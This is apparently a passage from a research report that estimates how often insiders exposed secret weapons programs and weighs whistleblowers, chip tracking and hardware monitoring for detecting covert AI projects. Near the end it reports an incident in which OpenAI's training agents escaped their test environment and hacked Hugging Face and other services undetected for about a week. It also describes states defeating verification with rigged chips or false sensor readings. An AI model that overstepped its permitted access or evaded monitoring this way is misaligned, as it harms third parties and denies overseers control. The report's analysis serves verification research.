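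| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | Volunteer insider | Inspection | 1991 | 9 | Medium |
| Soviet Novichok agents | Early 1970s | 1991–92 | Volunteer insider | Russia's prosecution of him | 1991–92 | 20 | Medium |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | Inspection | Satellite images of suspected waste sites | 1993 | 3 | High |
| South Africa's finished bombs | 1979 | 1993 | Self-declaration | Inspection | 1993 | 14 | Medium |
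| Iraq's biological program | 1985 | 1994–95 | Inspection, with suppliers' records | Iraq's admission | 1995 | 10 | Medium |
| Libya's centrifuge program | 1995 | 2000–03 | Recruited agent at a supplier | Interdiction, then visits | 2003 | 5–8 | Medium |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2001 | 2001–02 | Technical intelligence | Inspection | 2002 | 1 | Medium |
| Iran's Amad Plan | Late 1990s | 2004 | Unidentified human source | Inspection and a stolen archive | 2005 | 5 | Low |
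| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2006–07 | Stolen documents | Satellite images | 2008 | 5–6 | Medium |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2002, again from 2006 | By 2008 | Recruited agent | Iran's declaration | 2009 | 2–6 | Low |
| North Korea's enrichment hall | About 2009 | 2010 | Self-declaration | Visiting American scientist | 2010 | 1 | Low |
| Libya's undeclared chemical stock | 2004 | 2011 | Self-declaration by a successor government | Inspection | 2011 | 8 | High |
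| Syria's undeclared chemical work | 2013 | 2014–15 | Inspection | Later attacks and recovered munitions | 2015 | 1 | Medium |

The list omits Syria's original chemical arsenal, Syria's reactor fuel and Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan because nobody has established when or how outsiders first learned of them. It includes the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was not a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, because the radar secretly broke an arms treaty. Without the radar, insiders would account for 6 of 20 discoveries, or 30 percent.

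Only three entries are rated high confidence, and an insider was not first in any of them. One reason is that spy agencies rarely reveal what their agents reported and when.

### The share under four definitions

An insider who didn't supply the first specific evidence might still have supplied the cue that pointed outsiders in the right direction, or confirmed something they already suspected. The second column of figures below counts insiders who did any of these three things. It adds Frits Veerman, who warned the Dutch about A. Q. Khan before British officials noticed Pakistan's purchases, and Dieter Gerhardt, who reported on Vastrap to Moscow either before or after the Soviet satellite found it.

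| Who counts as an insider | First source | Any essential contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only | 3 of 21: 14% (3–36%) | 4 of 21: 19% (5–42%) |
| Volunteers and recruited agents | 6 of 21: 29% (11–52%) | 8 of 21: 38% (18–62%) |

The ranges in brackets are exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 percent confidence intervals. Volunteers supplied 3 of the 21 discoveries, which gives an interval of 3 to 36 percent. If their true share were 3 percent, the chance of three or more such cases among 21 would be about 2.5 percent, and if it were 36 percent, the chance of three or fewer would be about the same. Any share between those values is reasonably compatible with the record. If there had been three insider cases among only ten discoveries, the interval would be 7 to 65 percent.

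Counting Veerman in the second column is generous, because British officials may well have found the purchases without him. But that column leaves out Hussein Kamel and Mordechai Vanunu, who came forward after outsiders had detected the programs they worked on but still changed what outsiders knew. Adding them raises the volunteers' share to 6 of 21 and the combined share to 10 of 21, almost half.

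The row for volunteers is the relevant one for schemes that rely on people coming forward, such as the whistleblower channels proposed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

### How the disputed cases move the result

Four disputes matter most for the count of first sources. The table below changes one coding at a time and then combines the changes.

| If it turned out that ... | Volunteers first | Volunteers or recruited agents first |
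|---|---|---|
| The present codings are right | 3 (14%) | 6 (29%) |
| Gerhardt's report sent the Soviet satellite to Vastrap | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| The Iranian exile group NCRI had a volunteer inside Natanz, who came first | 4 (19%) | 7 (33%) |
| Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer in Khan's network, was first to reveal Natanz | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| Another source revealed Libya's centrifuges before Tinner did | 3 (14%) | 5 (24%) |
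| A Syrian scientist willingly gave Israel the Al Kibar photographs | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| Gerhardt, the NCRI's volunteer and the Syrian scientist were all first | 4 (19%) | 9 (43%) |

Tinner deserves more credit for the detection of Natanz than the coding gives him. According to Hansen, American intelligence did not know about Iran's growing cooperation with Khan until 2000, the year the CIA reportedly recruited its Swiss source in the network. The source confirmed American suspicions about Iran, but may not have known where the centrifuges would go.

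Resolving any one dispute differently would change the combined share by at most five percentage points, which is small compared with the margin of error, but several resolved in the same direction would change it more. Three discoveries (Vastrap, Rabta and the Amad Plan) have no settled first source, and the calculation counts them as not first revealed by an insider. Without them, volunteers were first in 3 of 18 cases (17 percent), and volunteers and recruited agents together were first in 6 of 18 (33 percent).

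The codings of the three volunteer cases could also be wrong, since each has only medium confidence. All three are unlikely to be wrong, but even one error would cut the volunteers' share to 10 percent.

### How long insiders took

The median lag was 10 years for the six activities that insiders revealed first and 3 years for the other 15. The difference does not depend on one or two extreme cases, since the insider case had the longer lag in 78 of the 90 possible pairs of an insider case and one of the others. These calculations use the midpoint where the main table gives a range. Taiwan's lag is a maximum.

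Starting dates explain some of this. Biopreparat's time to detection is measured from its founding by the Soviet Union, while Natanz's is measured from the start of construction, although Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret since 1985. Measuring all three Iranian activities from 1985 raises the medians to 13.5 years for insiders and 3.5 years for other sources, which widens the gap.

How visible the work was probably explains more of the delay in detection than whether the source was an insider. Satellites detect the activities that are easy to see, often within a few years, which leaves the harder ones to other sources. The weapons and programs that took longest to discover without an insider were also hard to see from above: South Africa's finished bombs took 14 years, Iraq's biological program took 10 and Libya's chemical shells took 8.

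Recruited agents revealed programs sooner than volunteers did, with a median of 6.5 years against 16. Each group has only three cases, but the difference makes sense because an intelligence service can look for someone with access as soon as it becomes suspicious, while a volunteer has to decide to speak and then find a safe way to do it.

### A yearly detection rate

The insiders' share of first detections covers only the secrets that came out. Someone planning an agreement will also want to know how likely an insider is to expose a hidden program within a given time. A simple way to estimate this is to divide the number of insider detections by the total number of years the 21 activities stayed hidden.

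The lags add up to 133.5 program-years. Insiders made six detections in that time, a rate (r) of 6 ÷ 133.5 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percent a year. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one insider detection within t years is 1 − exp(−rt). That chance is 20 percent for five years, 36 percent for ten and 59 percent for twenty.

For volunteers alone, r is 3 ÷ 133.5, or about 2.2 percent a year. That gives an 11 percent chance of detection within five years, 20 percent within ten and 36 percent within twenty. The exact intervals for the ten-year chance are again wide, running from 5 to 48 percent for volunteers alone and from 15 to 62 percent when recruited agents are included.

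The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the same kind of formula to leaks, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the chance of exposure next year is the same however long the secret has lasted. The weapons record does not fit this assumption. The 21 activities accumulated 112.5 program-years within their first decade of concealment, and volunteers exposed only one in that time, Iraq's enrichment program in its ninth year. Volunteers made two detections in the remaining 21 program-years, all from activities more than ten years old.

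If we count only the first-decade record, the chance that a volunteer exposes a new program within ten years falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, or from 36 to 23 percent with recruited agents included. These figures are the better guide for a program that has just started, though one more early defector would have doubled the 8 percent figure.

The age of the program may not be the real cause either. All three volunteer detections came between 1989 and 1992, two as the Soviet Union opened up and collapsed, and one just after Iraq lost a war. Volunteers were first in none of the 17 discoveries outside those four years, which is compatible with a true share of up to 20 percent. Choosing those years after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast. Still, political upheaval seems to have done more to bring these volunteers forward than the slow accumulation of opportunities that the formula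 assumes.

### Why a rate per worker is fragile

Larger programs have more people who could talk, so one rough measure is the number of first detections per worker-year. Smithson estimates that Biopreparat had about 30,000 weapons staff, and the program stayed hidden for 16 years. If staffing was constant, that is one first detection in 480,000 worker-years, or about 2 per million.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did a similar calculation for three exposed American secrets. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it came out, and used that to estimate a yearly rate of exposure per person.

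| Secret | People | Years to exposure | Estimated leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes's lowest rate is close to Biopreparat's, and applied to 30,000 people it gives an 84 percent chance of exposure within 16 years. This apparent fit with the Soviet case is probably a coincidence, because Soviet staff faced the KGB and lacked the newspapers and courts available to American staff. Both rates also share the flaw of counting entire staffs. Grimes did so deliberately for the surveillance agency, though most of its employees probably knew nothing of the program.

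The same problem is severe in Biopreparat. Perhaps only 200 of its staff officially knew that the work was offensive. Dividing by 200 instead of 30,000 gives roughly 310 detections per million worker-years, 150 times the lower rate. For a new program with 300 staff, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 0.6 percent at the low rate and 61 percent at the high one. Neither estimate is much use, because choosing between them depends on how many people had guessed what their institute was for.

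Even headcounts are uncertain. RAND describes the deception around the South African, Iraqi and Indian nuclear programs as involving thousands of people in each country, while the usual figure for South Africa's bomb program is about 1,000 over its whole life. Staffing also changes from year to year. Grimes's original formula allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. His *Correction* (2016) fixes this by adding up the risk year by year. Nobody has published the yearly staff figures needed to do this for Biopreparat.

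The per-worker leak rate depends on what counts as a leak. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most careless remarks never reach a foreign government in a form it can use, so a rate based on those investigations would be far higher than one based on first detections.

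The Biopreparat estimate depends on a single event, Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989. Without it, the estimate for that year would have been zero. The exact 95% confidence interval for one detection in 480,000 worker-years runs from about 0.05 to 12 per million, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about the headcount.

### Secrets and warnings missing from the count

The most obvious gap is programs that nobody ever found. If there were five of these, each hidden for 20 years, they would add 100 program-years and no detections. The yearly detection rate for all insiders would fall from 4.5 to 2.6 percent, and the ten-year chance would fall from 36 to 23 percent, but the insider share of known discoveries would not change.

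Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to let others know they have it, and changes of government tend to expose old secrets. These reasons are persuasive for finished arsenals, but much less so for biological weapons, which are illegal and bring no prestige, or for projects that a government quietly abandoned while it stayed in power.

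The table also omits some programs that did come to light. Baker notes that IAEA inspectors missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea, and the table includes neither. It also leaves out the Manhattan Project, although the National Academies point out that the Soviet Union learned its outline and many technical details from people associated with it. Adding the project as an insider case would raise the combined share to 7 of 22, or 32 percent. Its absence reflects a general slant in the record, which mostly consists of what Western governments learned about other countries.

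The insider share also leaves out insiders who would have come forward after a program was detected. Someone at Natanz might have been ready to talk in 2003, but the plant was public by then. If satellites improve, the share will fall even if insiders talk as often as before. The yearly rate partly avoids this problem because it stops counting a program's years once anyone detects it. However, that only works if the programs satellites catch early are otherwise similar to the rest, and huge construction sites differ from laboratories in more than visibility. In the table, the easy-to-see sites drop out early and contribute few years.

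Some leaders may also have dropped plans for secret weapons programs because they feared their engineers would talk, and the count leaves out any such abandoned plans. None of the 21 cases documents such a decision. The closest example is Iraq, which rushed out new admissions in August 1995 because it expected Kamel to reveal the same information. If this kind of deterrence is common, the governments that went ahead were the ones most confident that their staff would stay silent, and the record understates how often people would talk elsewhere.

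The cases are not independent, either. Four of the 21 secrets were Soviet, including a germ-weapons site, so one state's habits strongly affect the totals. Khan's network links Pakistan, Libya and Iran, and one agent inside it could have contributed to two discoveries. As a rough check, we can count each country once. A volunteer was first in at least one discovery in 2 of the 10 countries, and some kind of insider was first in 5 of the 10. The exact intervals are then 3 to 56 percent and 19 to 81 percent. This check favors insiders, because a country with several secrets has several chances to qualify, but it better reflects how little information the record contains.

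### Comparison with earlier reviews

Baker's 2023 review comes closest to counting how many first detections came from insiders. It covers the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the hidden sites in any of the four states.

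That agrees with the table, where inspectors usually appear in the confirmation column. Inspectors did detect North Korea's undeclared plutonium, but they did so by sampling a declared plant. The two counts measure different things. Baker asked who told the IAEA, and "an intelligence tip" can begin with a satellite, as at Natanz, or with a burglary, as at Al Kibar. Inspectors' dependence on intelligence services is therefore weak evidence of how much those services depend on insiders.

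Jeffrey Richelson's history of American nuclear intelligence, *Spying on the Bomb*, covers more countries, and Hansen draws on it heavily. Hansen concludes that American intelligence has been right about clandestine nuclear programs more often than not. India, which the table leaves out, shows how uneven the record is. American analysts missed the preparations for its 1974 test because they thought the drilling was a search for water or oil. They detected preparations in 1982 and 1995, and India called off both tests. In 1998 India worked at night, hid its cables and encrypted its messages, and the CIA apparently could not recruit anyone who knew about the tests. Hansen does not credit an insider with the 1982 or 1995 detection, so adding those two cases would lower the combined insider share to 6 of 23, or 26 percent.

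According to History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators*, American agencies correctly judged in 1977 that South Africa's acquisition of nuclear weapons could be delayed but not prevented, then lost track of the bomb program in the 1980s.

Other researchers have scored intelligence forecasts. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programs, found that the United States had overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* reports the accuracy of such assessments by country. This research evaluates what analysts concluded about a country rather than who first told them about a site.

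*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, bears on how much a first detection is worth. It found that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make the assessments more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence expected to give six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one, but acknowledged that India could hide preparations for a simple demonstration. It gave no warning before India exploded its first device underground in 1974.

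## What the record implies for detecting breaches of AI agreements

In the weapons record, volunteers exposed hidden programs at a rate of about 2.2 percent a year, or 4.5 percent with recruited agents included. A secret AI project might take only a year or two, so at those rates it would probably finish before an insider revealed it. But AI developers differ from weapons institutes in ways that could make the rate much higher or lower, and much depends on who has signed the agreement.

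States that sign a treaty have intelligence services that can recruit agents as well as wait for volunteers, so the higher rate is the better starting point for them. Companies that agree among themselves to limit training or research have no satellites or spies, and they cannot search a rival's offices unless the agreement allows it. The volunteer rate is therefore the starting point for companies. It probably understates how readily their staff would talk, because they can resign, join a competitor or speak to a journalist, which almost nobody at Biopreparat could do.

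### What the proposals expect of insiders

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 ways to verify compliance with a ban on research that would make the most advanced AI more capable. Eight deal with covert projects, and Scher puts whistleblowers first. He wants anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. He ranked the methods by informally weighing their costs and benefits, and gives no measurement of how often insiders have exposed secret projects. He cites the Butler review, which dealt largely with Britain's false intelligence on Iraq, for the methods that once detected weapons programs.

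*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^22 would need its approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Whistleblowers would help to find hidden chips, alongside customs records, power data and inspections. Whistleblowers would matter more for the treaty's ban on research, which would be verified largely through their reports and interviews.

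*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Much of the hardware still needs years of work, whereas states could set up whistleblower programs with little preparation. But the paper calls the effectiveness of these programs "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are.

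Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more confident in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judging whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and citing strong precedent. The weapons record supports the more cautious view. Insiders have exposed secret programs, but when they were the first to do so, the programs had been running for a median of ten years.

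In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and suppliers keep records of their customers. In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence.

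Even a small percentage of the world's chips can be a lot of chips. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of roughly 200 million in the world. A government would also need to know how likely someone is to report hardware that could be hidden, which these figures don't measure. The scenario relies partly on future lie detectors to make each side confident that the other has no secret project.

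### Large data centers and small experiments

The largest data centers are about as hard to hide as a plutonium reactor. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so about 180,000 of them would give off the 250 megawatts of heat that make a reactor visible to infrared satellites. A cluster of 200 chips needs only about as much power as the centrifuge plant that the National Academies considered hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building.

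A secret project could fall anywhere between these extremes. In a post about cheating on the draft treaty, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the treaty, guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. They would draw 14 to 700 megawatts. A project at the low end could blend in with ordinary industrial sites, especially if the owner spread the chips over several buildings.

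Even the low end would be enough to break the treaty quickly. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips working together would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations, which would take 12 days at that speed. Preparing such a run takes much longer, but the run itself, the most visible part of the violation, could be over before an analyst looked at the building a second time.

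Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well outsiders track chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, less than half the median estimate of 660,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy around 430 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give.

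This is much worse than the 98.5 percent that the AI Futures Project expects, though the comparison is partly unfair. China has no duty to help enforce American export controls, but under a treaty it would open its own records to inspectors. But most smugglers are traders looking for a profit, whereas a government that meant to cheat could use its customs service and police to hide the chips.

Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed around half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reads the same study as showing that about two-thirds needed fewer than 16, so a team could do most of this work without exceeding the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. But many ideas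 that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team breaking the treaty would eventually need more chips to be sure its ideas worked, which would make it easier to find.

Technical intelligence will probably find the largest data centers first, as it found the Krasnoyarsk radar. Research and small clusters give outsiders little to observe, so staff are the main hope for detecting them. Insiders who help may also work outside the cheating country. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. An employee at either company who noticed a false customer would be in a similar position to the agent in A. Q. Khan's network who reported on Libya. However, China is building its own supply chain, and its employees would be much harder for foreigners to reach.

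### How many people must know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A researcher there guesses that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present pace if the best 500 stopped working on it.

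A small project has fewer people who might leak, but intelligence services would also have fewer people to watch and approach. If several dozen well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, that alone could alert them. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which someone working for the authorities pretends to be hiring researchers for a secret project, or looking to buy or rent chips for one. Researchers and chip owners would then wonder whether any offer was real, which would make it harder for a secret project to get staff or chips.

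A ban would also change who takes part. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once the work became a crime. The people who continued would probably be those most committed to the work or most afraid of their government, and so the least likely to talk. A disclosure rate taken from today's AI staff would therefore be too high for a secret state project.

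The organizers can also limit what most of the staff know. A technician who replaces broken chips does not need to know what the chips are computing, just as the Soviet virus institute Vector did not officially tell most of its employees what their work was for. An AI researcher would be harder to deceive about an experiment's purpose, but could easily believe that the government had permission to run it.

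### Projects that last two years

In the weapons cases, insiders had years to notice, hesitate and find someone to tell. No insider was the first to reveal any of the 21 activities within its first two years, except possibly at Fordow, where the lag may have been as short as two years. Using the midpoints of the estimated lags, the first two years of the 21 activities total 39 program-years, with no insider detections. That record is still compatible with a chance of up to 17 percent that an insider would be the first to reveal an activity within two years.

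Corporate and government scandals seem to come to light faster than secret weapons programs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from published lists of notable whistleblowers. At least two-thirds of them made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date was known, it lasted a median of three years.

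The sample cannot be used to estimate a rate because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, it leaves out people who reported something to no effect and cases that nobody reported. It is also mostly American. It does suggest that people who report often do so quickly, so a two-year project might last long enough for someone to report it. But half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, and an internal complaint about a secret project would only warn its managers.

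### Freedom to leave, rewards and protection

AI researchers in democracies can quit and criticize their employer in the same week. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in February 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Under the coding rule, a public warning counts as a first detection only if it identifies a particular breach, but people who can resign and publish could also report a breach if they saw one.

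If AI companies make an agreement with each other, engineers' freedom to change jobs may do more to reveal breaches than any formal channel. Engineers who leave a company have a good idea of how large its training runs were and which rules it ignored. Confidentiality agreements discourage them from disclosing this, but companies that were serious about a joint limit could agree not to enforce those clauses against anyone who reports a breach.

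Whistleblowers still risk retaliation. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of those in Beri and Baker's sample, and four of the 30 received death threats. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a stake in the question, but fear of losing a job also deterred potential whistleblowers in more than 40 percent of Beri and Baker's 30 cases. The think tank IFP wants Congress to include whistleblower protections in a law on AI systems that do AI research.

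Money could persuade some people to accept the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend a similar share for AI. Financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons.

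The SEC's method of rewarding informants from the fines it collects would work less well between states, because a government that runs a secret project will not pay a fine. Treaty members would need their own reward fund and a safe way to get an informant's family out of the country, as the CIA did for Chang Hsien-yi. Large rewards would also tempt people to invent secret projects, as Curveball did.

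These factors raise the rate of insider disclosure at companies in open societies, but have much less effect in closed ones. Under a treaty between the United States and China, American staff could therefore reveal American cheating fairly easily, while Chinese staff would face risks closer to those that kept Biopreparat's scientists quiet. The risks to staff on an American project run as a classified military program would fall somewhere in between.

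### When AI systems do the research

AI systems may soon replace many of the people who might otherwise expose a secret project. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans were still important to AI research, but that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would probably do a substantial share of it and perhaps all. From then on, he argues, a secret project would need only computing power. It would still need some guards and repair staff and a few leaders, but it could do without hundreds of researchers who understand the work.

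Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would also do little against a government that controls its own copy of a system and can retrain it to obey. It would be more practical for inspectors to read everything an AI system writes in a declared data center, which would be hard to justify with human employees.

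### A worked example of 500 people for two years

Suppose 500 people work on a secret AI project for two years, for a total of 1,000 person-years. The table applies the yearly and per-worker formulas from the weapons record to this project. The two per-worker rates come from Biopreparat, one based on its whole weapons staff and the other on the roughly 200 people who officially knew the purpose.

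| Assumption | Chance that an insider exposes the project |
|---|---|
| Yearly rate for volunteers | 4.4% |
| Yearly rate for volunteers and recruited agents | 8.6% |
| Yearly rate for volunteers, from the first decade of each program only | 1.8% |
| Yearly rate for volunteers, made ten times higher | 36% |
| Rate per worker, from Biopreparat's whole weapons staff | 0.2% |
| Rate per worker, from those who officially knew | 27% |
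| The same, but only 50 of the 500 know the purpose | 3% |
| The same, all 500 know, but the project takes six months | 8% |
| The same, all 500 know for two years, and each is ten times likelier to speak | 96% |
| The same, each is ten times likelier to speak, but AI cuts the project to 50 people for six months | 8% |

The results range from 0.2 to 96 percent, so the formulas alone cannot give a reliable estimate, but they do show which assumptions matter. The largest single jump, from 0.2 to 27 percent, again comes from changing who counts as knowing the secret. The tenfold increase for freedom and legal protection is only illustrative, because nobody has measured their effect. The last row shows that AI could cancel even that gain by reducing the staff and shortening the work.

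The per-worker formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. In a real project, the same recruiters choose everyone and the same security service watches them. If one employee is too loyal or too frightened to talk, the others probably are too, so a larger staff raises the chance of a leak by less than the formula implies.

For an even chance of exposure within two years, the yearly rate would have to be about 35 percent, 15 times the volunteer rate in the weapons record. Among 500 people, that would require each person to have only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of speaking in any one year. That seems a modest rate to expect of Californian software engineers with a legal right to report, but it may be too high for vetted staff in a closed military compound.

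For a secret project run by a state, 2 to 9 percent over two years seems the most defensible starting figure. This range covers the first three rows of the table and is within the 17 percent limit from the record's early years. The figure should be much higher for a company breaking an agreement with its rivals, but the weapons cases can't show how much higher.

### How incidents at AI developers came out

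No AI agreement of this kind has been in force long enough to produce a record of breaches. The closest evidence is broken promises and unreported incidents at AI companies, and the best documented examples all involve OpenAI.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share. Baker and colleagues cite the report as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their safety commitments. Detecting breaches of an agreement between companies would depend on similar reports, because outsiders had no way to measure how OpenAI divided its chips between teams.

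The other examples come from 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training got out of their test environment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from the company's conference talk. By 26 May the agents had gained indirect access to the internet through an internal server. On 4 July their activity crashed the server, which led OpenAI to revoke the credentials they had compromised. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only when it asked for other credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been because of the attack. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, cites a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed.

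OpenAI then disclosed that the agent had also entered four other services, according to Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). In September, researchers who had reviewed the activity revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

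The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives of the danger months before the agents escaped. The executives wanted to release their models on time and did not act.

| What came out | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A safety team had not received the computing power OpenAI promised | People familiar with the team, through the press | 10 months |
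| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The attack came to light at Hugging Face, and OpenAI then recognized its own agents | About a week or more |
| The agent entered four other services | OpenAI | Weeks |
| Agents had probed Hugging Face in May | Outside researchers | About 4 months |
| Executives had ignored two employees' warnings | The press, from internal emails | Months |

These delays are all far shorter than those in the weapons record, which is encouraging for agreements between companies. But the sample contains only incidents that became known, and four of the five rows describe one episode. The escape was also an accident that left traces on other people's computers, which a training run that secretly exceeded an agreed limit would not do. The broken promise of 2023 is a better guide to that kind of breach, and the information about it came from people close to the work.

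The two employees' emails show a weakness in relying on staff to report problems. The employees noticed the problem in time, but they reported it to people who had a reason to ignore it. A rule that let them take the warning to an outside body might have changed the outcome, if that body had the power to act before the release date.

### Will AI make human sources more or less valuable?

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more valuable. AI makes it easy to fabricate documents, images and messages, so agencies will need people whose reliability they have tested over years to confirm what their instruments collect. AI will also make electronic communications less secure, so the article predicts a return to old methods such as the dead drop, where an agent leaves a package in a hidden place for someone else to collect.

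The article appeared in the journal of an agency that recruits spies, but its point about fabrication is sound. The point applies mainly to recruited agents. A volunteer who brings documents has no history of reliable reporting, and AI makes such documents less convincing than Mordechai Vanunu's photographs were in 1986. Volunteers will need evidence that someone can check physically, such as the address of a building or the serial numbers of its chips.

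The opposing argument is that better monitoring will make human sources less important. If AI chips keep secure logs of their work, inspectors could learn more about a training run than most of the data center's staff know. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. They also warn that cheaters could probably get around hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. If that progress comes, hardware could overtake whistleblowers as the main check on declared data centers.

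Chip logs would not reveal undeclared data centers, because an unregistered chip sends its logs to no one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than their six main layers of verification. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban. AI may help analysts search satellite images and customs records for these sites, but a small cluster in a rented warehouse leaves very little for them to find.

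Monitoring devices would also create new secrets for insiders to reveal. A state could build a hidden flaw into its chips or feed false readings to a power meter, and the engineers who did it would know. Baker and colleagues intend whistleblower programs to cover this kind of cheating too. An engineer could identify a rigged sensor, and inspectors with access to the site could then take it apart.
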